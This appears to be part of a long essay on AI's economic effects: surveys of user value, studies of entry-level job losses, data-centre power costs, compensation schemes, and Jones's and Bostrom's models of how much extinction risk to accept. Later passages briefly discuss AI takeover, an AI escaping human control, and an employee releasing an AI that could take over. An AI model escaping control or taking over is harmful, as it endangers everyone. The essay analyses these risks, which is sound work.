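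Outside programming, how people use AI seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is. In the Turkish experiment, both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but only one harmed learning. In Denmark, workers used existing chatbots more when their employers supported it. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, those figures were 93% and 28%. Humlum and Vestergaard caution that this comparison does not show that employer support caused the difference, since employers may offer training where chatbots are most useful.

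Consumer surplus, as estimated from surveys, grew by $56 billion between July 2025 and March 2026. About $31 billion of that came from a higher value per user, $19 billion from more users, and the rest from the two increases combined. Better models are one plausible reason for the higher value, and habit is another. From March to July 2026, however, value per user fell slightly and all the growth came from new users, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, even though companies kept releasing more capable models.

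Despite that fall, the newer models may have been better for people who already used AI. If 100 users value AI at $124 a month and 10 newcomers join who value it at $50, the average drops to about $117 even though nobody values it less. Four months is also a short time for people to find new uses.

The median regular user valued AI at about $37 a month more than the median infrequent user. After adjusting for frequency of use and other differences, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people with a paid subscription, which usually gives access to stronger models, valued AI only about $3 more on top of the fee. Three-quarters of users had no paid subscription. Many people apparently find the free version good enough for what they do now, though they cannot yet judge uses that only a future system would make possible.

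These surveys measure the value of having AI compared with having none, which is B₂ in the earlier formula. The decision depends on B₂ − B₁, the added value of the more capable system, which none of them measures directly. Researchers could get closer by asking users how much they would want to be paid to go back to last year's model for a month. The receptionist might want $100 to give up chatbots altogether but only $5 to use the older one, and the $5 is the amount to compare with the extra cost of the newer system.

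## What the disruption has cost, and who pays

The receptionist can say roughly how much a better chatbot helps her, but she can't see most of the harm it does. The people harmed may include a graduate who never gets an interview, or a family who live near a data centre. Researchers know most about the effects on jobs, though their studies disagree.

### The job market in late 2026

AI has not put large numbers of Americans out of work. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected it to add 90,000. But employers had added an average of 86,000 jobs a month from January to October, up from 9,700 a month in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

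The low unemployment rate makes the job market look slightly stronger than it is, because people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. The labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people in a year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Economists mentioned retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons. The number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, so there is little sign that workers are giving up out of discouragement.

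AI has also created manual jobs. Spending on data centre construction reached a record annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the rate a year earlier. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Hindustan Times attributes these gains partly to the AI boom. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

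Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports no rise in the share of unemployed people who come from jobs that AI can do. If AI were causing mass unemployment, that share should be rising. But national figures can hide large losses in a small group, and the most worrying evidence concerns people at the start of their careers.

### How researchers score a job's exposure to AI

Most of these studies rank occupations by "exposure", roughly the share of the work that AI could do or speed up. In the most widely used version, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, people and GPT-4 took a government list of each occupation's tasks and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, ½ if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

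Suppose a receptionist at a medical practice has ten tasks. A model alone could speed up four, such as drafting letters. It could speed up another four, such as booking appointments, if it were linked to the practice's records. The last two, such as helping a patient out of a wheelchair, need a person. Her exposure score is (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

The score does not measure whether her employer uses AI, or whether AI would replace or help her. Anthropic's records of how people use Claude are more relevant to the second question because they distinguish conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it. But they cover only Anthropic's customers.

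### The 19% gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left the number of young workers in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025.

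The gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer people, not from 19% of young workers losing their jobs. Dismissals and resignations fell, and total employment in the age group was down only about 2%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and base pay hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it as a helper. That pattern fits AI as the cause better than a general slump. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extended to workers up to 30, so experience may protect workers less in clerical jobs, for example, than in law.

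Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, or that something else hurt educated young workers, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The most exposed occupations had also boomed in the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT's release, but by late 2022 they had returned to where they were before the boom, and they kept falling.

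The payroll records also over-represent large firms. For 2022 to 2024, they show a gap of about 13% between the most and least exposed groups. A national census survey shows a gap of about 2%, which could be due to chance. Records that employers file with the government are closer to the payroll figures. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used these records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. At most a quarter of the relative decline came from higher interest rates.

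### Remote work or AI?

The main rival explanation is that employers hire fewer beginners because more people work from home. Managers find it harder to supervise beginners they rarely meet, and those beginners learn more slowly, so training them is a worse investment.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires in a highly exposed occupation, relative to a much less exposed one. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote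 work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from chance.

The timing helps their case. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, said in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. The New York Fed also found that remote work, not AI, explained the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

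Rankings of jobs by AI exposure and by ease of remote work overlap heavily, so the jobs where they differ are important evidence. Receptionists and bank tellers, for example, are highly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers also grew more slowly in the more exposed jobs among those that are hard to do remotely. When they applied a method close to Lambert and Schindler's to their own payroll data, AI still predicted a falling share of juniors. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job adverts.

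The studies also measure different things. Suppose a firm that used to hire 10 juniors and 10 experienced workers a year now hires 5 of each. Junior hiring has halved, but juniors are still half of all new hires, so a study of their share would find no change. This may be happening. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites an IMF study of 110 economies, which found that adverts for exposed occupations fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Lambert and Schindler acknowledge that their results cover only the balance between juniors and seniors, up to 2025.

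Unemployment figures also miss graduates who take jobs that don't require a degree, such as bar work. Fairlie and Wu's 2026 paper, as summarised by Rost and Stephany, found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. But about 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, and 5.6% were unemployed, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). EPI's *Class of 2026* doubts that AI is behind the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less exposed to AI.

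Studies of job adverts disagree as well. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, compared American occupations that were similarly exposed to AI but differed in how easily AI could replace them. Adverts for the more replaceable occupations fell 6% relative to the others in the first year and 18% by the third. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) used exposure alone and found little sign of a decline caused by AI. Exposure includes both jobs AI replaces and jobs it helps, so measuring it alone could easily hide losses among the jobs AI replaces.

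The Danish study found no clear effect on hours or earnings, either for individual chatbot users or for whole workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that some users had moved into better-paid occupations, though too few to raise average earnings. Their records end 18 months before the American payroll data do. Together, the studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some American occupations, but the effect could be much smaller than 19%.

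### What faster progress would change

In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In a US labour force of 170.5 million, 10% unemployment would mean about 17 million people unemployed, 10 million more than in November 2026. Nothing like that has happened so far, but the five years he gave don't end until 2030. Altman now thinks the "jobs apocalypse" he predicted for entry-level work probably won't happen, according to the trade publication UNLEASH (2026).

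The speed of displacement affects who bears the loss as well as how large it is. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation and 10,000 leave every year to retire or do something else. If AI reduces the work by 5% in a year, employers can hire 5,000 newcomers instead of 10,000 and dismiss nobody. If it reduces the work by 30%, they hire nobody and dismiss 20,000. The present pattern of less hiring and few dismissals matches slow displacement, which shuts out some newcomers. Faster displacement would also take jobs from people with mortgages and 20 years in the trade.

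They would also be looking for work at the same time. The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the rest of their careers, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

More capable AI could also remove the protection that complex work still gives some beginners. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, and randomly assigned them either routine or complex tasks to fill. Managers given complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. That reluctance would probably weaken if AI became good at work that requires judgement. Firms might still take years to reorganise, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect,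 which would give workers more time to adjust.

### Who lost out in earlier upheavals

In a 1993 study, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed Pennsylvania workers who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s. More than five years later, the workers still earned about 25% less than they could have expected, a loss of $10,000 a year for someone who would have earned $40,000. Pennsylvania's heavy industry was in deep trouble at the time, so the figure may be too high for an office clerk in a healthy economy. But the study shows that losses continue after people find new jobs, and the unemployment rate does not measure those losses.

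Trade with China gave Americans cheaper goods from the 1990s on, while factories closed in the towns that had made those goods. Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues estimated that Chinese imports eliminated about two million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment in the worst-hit areas stayed low for more than a decade, partly because few people moved away. Government payments there replaced only about a tenth of the lost wages. Other economists have estimated that the country as a whole still gained slightly.

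During Britain's industrial revolution, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 but real wages rose by only 12%, according to the economic historian Robert Allen. Wages then grew faster than output until 1900. A weaver born in 1780 would probably have died before the typical worker saw much of the benefit. Historians still argue about the prices used to calculate real wages, and wars and a fast-growing population also held wages down. Even so, arguments that cite the industrial revolution as proof that technology enriches workers should include how long workers waited for the gains.

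### Electricity bills and data centre neighbours

Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to a report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. AI accounts for some of this use and much of the growth.

The effect on bills is clearest in the region where PJM manages the grid for about 67 million people, from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's auctions set the price paid to power stations for being available when demand peaks. That price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year starting June 2024 to $329.17 for the year starting June 2026. If a household needs 2 kilowatts at the peak and its supplier passes on the full price, its annual charge rises from about $21 to $240. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about 45% of the total cost of the later auction to data centres, including some not yet built.

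Data centres do not always raise bills. A big new customer can help to pay a grid's large fixed costs, such as wires and transformers. Researchers at the same laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, American states where demand grew most tended to have smaller price rises. Bills can rise when the grid runs short of power stations, or when a utility builds new lines for a data centre and charges everyone for them. Regulators can make the data centre pay instead, and in January 2026 Microsoft promised to accept electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres.

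Neighbours also complain about noise, water use and the exhaust from gas turbines like those that powered xAI's computers in Memphis. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after protests about water and power. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in three months of that year. Data centres employ few people once they are running, but they can pay a lot of tax. Loudoun County, Virginia, has so many data centres that it can charge homeowners a lower property tax rate.

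### A gain of $600 billion that leaves people poorer

Suppose a more capable AI makes most people better off by a total of $600 billion a year, while five million workers each lose $40,000 a year, or $200 billion in total. The winners could repay all of the workers' losses and keep $400 billion, so the change passes the compensation test even if they repay nothing. In that case, a worker who earned $60,000 before would now earn $20,000.

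It also matters who the winners are, although the compensation test gives the same answer however the gains are divided. Economists often assume that the same percentage change in income matters equally to a rich person and a poor one. They can then compare gains with losses by adding up the logarithm of each person's new income divided by their old income. If 300 million people on $60,000 share the $600 billion equally, they get $2,000 each, and the gains outweigh the losses by nearly two to one. If it all goes to a million shareholders who already make $600,000, the losses outweigh the gains by about eight to one.

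A gain on this scale is plausible. The IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates the labour cost of the time AI already saves worldwide at $2.7 trillion a year. But in developing countries, AI use is largely confined to a small group of professionals.

### Ways to share the gains

Most proposals would replace only part of a loss this large. The table applies three of them to the worker whose earnings fell from $60,000 to $20,000.

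| Scheme | What she would get | Share of her first year's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | $12,000 a year | 30% |
| Altman's 2021 plan for a national fund | $13,500 a year, if his forecast were right | 34% |
| Wage insurance on the terms of an existing US law for older workers | $10,000 in total | 25% |

A universal basic income pays everyone, whether or not they have lost anything. Nobody has to prove that AI took their job, but paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, more than five times the total gain in the example. Fully repaying the five million people who lost out would cost $200 billion.

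The largest American trial of such payments, which Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. In the first results, from 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. They spent more on food and rent and gave more help to others. Their stress fell in the first year, but the improvement then faded. The trial suggests that most people keep working when they receive such a sum, but it can't show what happens when millions lose their jobs at once or when taxpayers have to fund the payments. Ireland paid 2,000 artists, a group that AI may threaten, €325 a week in a trial from 2022 and then decided to continue the scheme.

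If the public owned shares in AI companies, people would have an income that grew with AI's profits. Under Altman's plan, large companies would give a public fund 2.5% of their value in shares every year, and landowners would pay it a 2.5% tax on their land. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion a year, or $100 for each of 250 million adults, so the fund would need many such companies to make the payments he predicted. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Economists who studied it found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to live on.

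The United States has enacted a small version for children. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American baby born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that hold shares in American companies, so a child could benefit if AI makes those companies richer, but a 50-year-old clerk gets nothing from the program.

Wage insurance is aimed more directly at her. It pays part of the difference when someone who lost a job takes a worse-paid one. Under an American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, people aged 50 or over could get half the difference for two years, up to $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme probably paid for itself in extra taxes and lower benefits.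 A Canadian trial of a similar payment in the 1990s had much smaller effects. The American payments also lasted only two years, while the loss can last more than five. The programme never covered workers who lost their jobs to software, and Congress let it lapse in 2022.

One way to fund all this is a tax on AI itself. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI companies might pay the government 3% of their revenue from each use of a model. At that rate, the industry would need sales of nearly $7 trillion a year to raise $200 billion. A higher rate would discourage useful AI as well as harmful AI, so many economists prefer to tax profits or large fortunes, though AI's owners can avoid some of those taxes by moving the money abroad.

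Existing tax law instead favours equipment and software over labour. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at about 5% after a 2017 reform. The 2025 law that created the children's accounts also let businesses once again deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. An employer pays 7.65% payroll tax on a receptionist's wages and nothing comparable on a software subscription. If the dental practice replaced a receptionist on $40,000 with an AI assistant that cost the same, it would save $3,060 a year in payroll tax.

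## Weighing the gains against a risk of catastrophe

The compensation test can't settle whether a chance of great wealth and long life is worth a chance of catastrophe, because human extinction would leave no one to compensate. Economists and philosophers have instead tried to work out how large a risk a sensible society would accept. Their answers range from about 2% to 97%, mostly because they assume different things about what people value.

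### How long to keep a dangerous machine running

The economist Charles Jones gives the simplest version of the sum in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. An advanced AI raises each person's consumption at a rate g a year, but each year of use carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years, T, for which to run it. Consumption grows by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that people survive to enjoy it is e^(−δT). Another year is worthwhile as long as

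g > δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%. The next year of AI brings a gain of 10% and an expected loss of 1% × 6 = 6%, so society should switch the machine on. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and life is worth more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this example.

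How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption is worth the same to a person, v rises slowly and reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. By then the total risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses value faster than in the logarithmic case. They measure this with a risk-aversion parameter, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. If the parameter is 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%, so the AI runs for about 4.5 years at a total risk of about 4%. If the parameter is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of about 2%.

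Jones says the 1% is invented, and a slightly higher figure changes the answer. At 2% a year, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's v of 6, so society should never switch the machine on. With growth of 10%, the dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7%.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction, which people take when they adopt the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for different benefits.

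| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little to wellbeing when risk aversion is 2. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's wellbeing is now 6 and can never exceed 7, however much she consumes. She would risk 6 points to gain at most 1, and ordinary growth would bring her much of that point anyway. With logarithmic utility, wellbeing has no ceiling, so society should accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is a reason to distrust the logarithmic results here, though logarithmic utility works well enough for comparing ordinary incomes.

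A longer life is different, because years of life gained and lost are the same kind of thing. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from about 5% to 29%. Nearly all of that comes from the extra years, since halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26% in Jones's formula.

If specialised or human-directed AI could halve the death rate, people would live longer whether or not anyone built a superhuman system. The superhuman system would then offer only faster growth, and by the same formula the acceptable risk would fall to about 4%. The dispute about safer tools is therefore important, because the case for accepting a large risk depends on medical advances that people could not get any other way.

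### Bostrom's risky operation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres on longer life. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person takes a pointless risk. The heart patient may die on the operating table, but will certainly die of the disease without an operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

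His first calculation is short. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

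The 97% limit depends heavily on assumptions that are easy to miss, and it is not a recommendation. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the limit drops to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too far away to count for much. If superintelligence doubled the human lifespan to 150, as Amodei hopes, a person with 40 years left would have about 115, and the limit would be 65%. Many people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, even though it would leave their expected remaining years unchanged.

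### How long to wait for a better surgeon

A patient may also postpone the operation until surgeons are better at it. Bostrom therefore asks how long people should wait if research keeps making superintelligence safer. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and the risk now is 50%. Waiting a year removes 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have been saved by a launch now, so the cost is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. At a risk of 20%, the gain and the cost are both about 2 points. In his simplest model, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

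(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (λ + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400) and λ is the speed at which the risk falls. With a tenth of the risk disappearing each year, this comes to about 19%. The table, taken from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay for several starting risks.

| Share of the risk that a year's work removes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
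|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying superhuman AI is worthwhile when the risk is high and research is reducing it. If research achieves nothing, people die while they wait and the AI gets no safer. If research progresses very quickly, a short wait is enough. The best delay is longest when progress is between these extremes. Valuing future years less usually lengthens the best delay. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, applying a 3% discount rate increases it from zero to 29 years.

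Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. He therefore favors building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause is about as long as the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work, but it comes later.

Bostrom's model assumes that the danger begins at launch, though he acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch. A system could cause a disaster during the pause meant to make it safe, as the Hugging Face attack suggests. If some of the risk begins when developers first run the system, there is less reason to hurry to that point.

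### The people who are not in the sum

Bostrom counts only people alive today. He says that including everyone who might live later would make human extinction central to the problem, and he leaves that analysis for another time. Including them can make a large difference. Suppose a ten-year delay led to the deaths of about 22% of the 8 billion people now alive, or 1.8 billion. If another 800 billion people would live as long as humanity survived, and the delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 8 billion of them on average. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for this reason.

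Jones shows that concern for future generations can justify taking more risk. When he gives later generations more weight, the acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7% to 3% at a risk aversion of 2. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and, with the birth rate unchanged, there would be more of them. This result assumes that the AI must be used now or never. If a later generation could build a safe version, the distant future would lose very little from a 50-year wait.

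Both papers also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Jones points out that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower all his limits. People alive today may have personal reasons to care about the difference. A critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that readers would still come away with a vague sense that faster is better. Bostrom replied that he does not claim his approach is correct, and studies it as one part of a more complicated view.

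Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient chooses her own operation, while a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it. Olson reports in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, writes that he may not reach 65 if AI causes a catastrophe, and calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent.

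No launch date suits everyone, so consent is more than a political demand. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch. In his simplest model, where a tenth of the risk disappears each year, a man with 10 years left should want a launch once the risk is below 48%, while a woman with 60 years left should wait until it is below 13%. If the man is the receptionist's father and the woman is the receptionist, they should want different launch dates under this model, though each may care more about the other's life than about their own.

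Whether the gamble is worthwhile also depends on income. In Jones's model with a risk aversion of 2, v is about 2.5 for someone who consumes half the American average and 13 for someone who consumes twice the average. Growth of 10% at a yearly risk of 2% is then a good gamble for the poorer person and a very bad one for the richer. Bostrom thinks a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore launch sooner. Both papers assume that the poor will share in the benefits, but this isn't certain, which makes his argument less convincing.

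Developers may also accept more risk than is good for humanity. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Better safety methods might therefore fail to reduce the danger. Suppose humanity should accept at most a 3% risk and a selfish developer would accept 15%. The developer would not launch at a 20% risk, but would launch if a safety method cut it to 10%, exposing everyone else to a risk they did not face before.

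### What waiting can teach

Waiting has value if people learn something in the meantime, because they can still launch later but cannot undo a launch. Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of being harmless and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody can tell which it will do. Success is worth 100 points and a catastrophe is worth −300. Launching at once is worth an average of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 points. Now suppose that five years of study would show whether the system is harmless, but the delay would lose a tenth of the benefits. People would launch only a harmless system, and the average result would be 0.8 × 90 = 72 points. If they learned nothing in those five years and launched anyway, the average would be 12 points, which is worse than launching at once.

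Jones leaves this out of his main calculation, but agrees that it may be best to delay until people can't reduce the risk any further. In *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed the best answer in some cases, and that some pauses were worthwhile in the new results.

Bostrom examines the value of learning by modeling developers who run a series of imperfect safety tests. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average delay from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let developers launch early. He concludes that people should choose a policy for responding to evidence instead of a fixed launch date. But such a policy helps only if the people in charge would delay after a bad result,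 even with competitors close behind.

Waiting can also destroy options. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to secret or military projects, or governments might build a control system that makes the world more totalitarian. Computers and methods might keep improving during the pause, so that AI ability jumped suddenly when it ended. A temporary pause might also turn into a permanent ban, and nobody would ever get the cures. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. Most are arguments about how to run a pause, and several would be less serious if governments capped computing power and kept existing systems available.

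### Whether happy machines would count

The calculations so far count only human welfare. Some philosophers would also count the welfare of future AI systems, if those systems could feel pleasure and pain. Suppose that people would have 1 unit of wellbeing in a world without AI, and that in a good future with AI, people would have 1 unit and AI systems would have 999. If the AI systems replaced humanity and stayed happy, total wellbeing would still be 999. Someone who cared only about the total would prefer that to a world without AI, even if human extinction were certain.

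Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacks this reasoning in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He objects to total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure minus suffering, whoever feels it. He argues that this view requires people to treat sentient AI systems impartially, and that such systems might turn energy into pleasure far more efficiently than people can. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives such beings 99.99% of all resources and people the remaining 0.01%. Hendrycks takes even this compromise as proof that the view puts AI systems ahead of people.

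Hendrycks thinks the danger is practical because people with utilitarian sympathies hold influential jobs at AI companies. If voters decided to keep people in control of AI permanently, a utilitarian employee might think this sacrificed too much future happiness and release an AI that could take over. Hendrycks quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These figures are only Critch's impressions, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the prominent people he names want humanity to end. He gives no example of a company putting AI welfare ahead of human survival.

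Replies in the forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* defend utilitarians on several grounds. Utilitarians may doubt that AI systems can feel anything, or fear that the systems would suffer. Even someone who wanted a universe full of happy machines would have to solve the control problem first, because an AI that escaped human control would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, which need not include anyone's happiness. Another participant answered that an uncontrolled AI might pursue its own wellbeing very successfully. A third complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and said slave owners would have disliked them too.

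Hendrycks prefers a theory called Eigenism, in which people should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This fits the way parents treat their children and would not require people to give way to machines. But people often feel closer to those of their own sex, race or nation, and critics in the thread asked whether the theory would justify favouring them.

Counting AI welfare can make almost any risk to people acceptable. But Bostrom's timing paper explicitly leaves out the moral status of digital minds, so rejecting AI welfare does not answer his argument about the 170,000 people who die each day.

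### What the experts guess

All these limits are useless without an estimate of the actual risk, and experts disagree about it enormously.

| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, average 14% |
| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, average 34% |
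| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
| LeCun, 2024 | AI catastrophe | Under 0.01% |
| Yudkowsky | AI catastrophe | Over 95% |

Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* is the source of the figures for Hubinger and Amodei. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

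Part of the spread comes from who was sampled, since people who attend a meeting about existential risk are likely to think the risk is high. The much larger survey of researchers also has critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomsayer's point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that misunderstandings about its methods have led people to underrate it. She had run another survey in 2024 but had not yet published the results.

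In RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry when answering in their own words. This is consistent with a median risk estimate of 5%, because a person can think there is a 5% chance of disaster and still worry more about a harm that is nearly certain.

Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past cases, so a 5% risk here is much less reliable than a 5% chance of rain. But anyone who declines to guess still has to decide whether to carry on, and carrying on means treating the risk as low enough. Jones notes that AI is most dangerous in the same futures in which it brings the greatest gains. It would therefore be inconsistent, for example, to combine the tiny risk estimated by a sceptic like LeCun with the cures Amodei predicts.

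The surveys also mix different questions. A researcher who thinks superhuman AI has a 50% chance of existing by 2100, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, would report a risk of 10%, but the decision whether to build it depends on the 20%.

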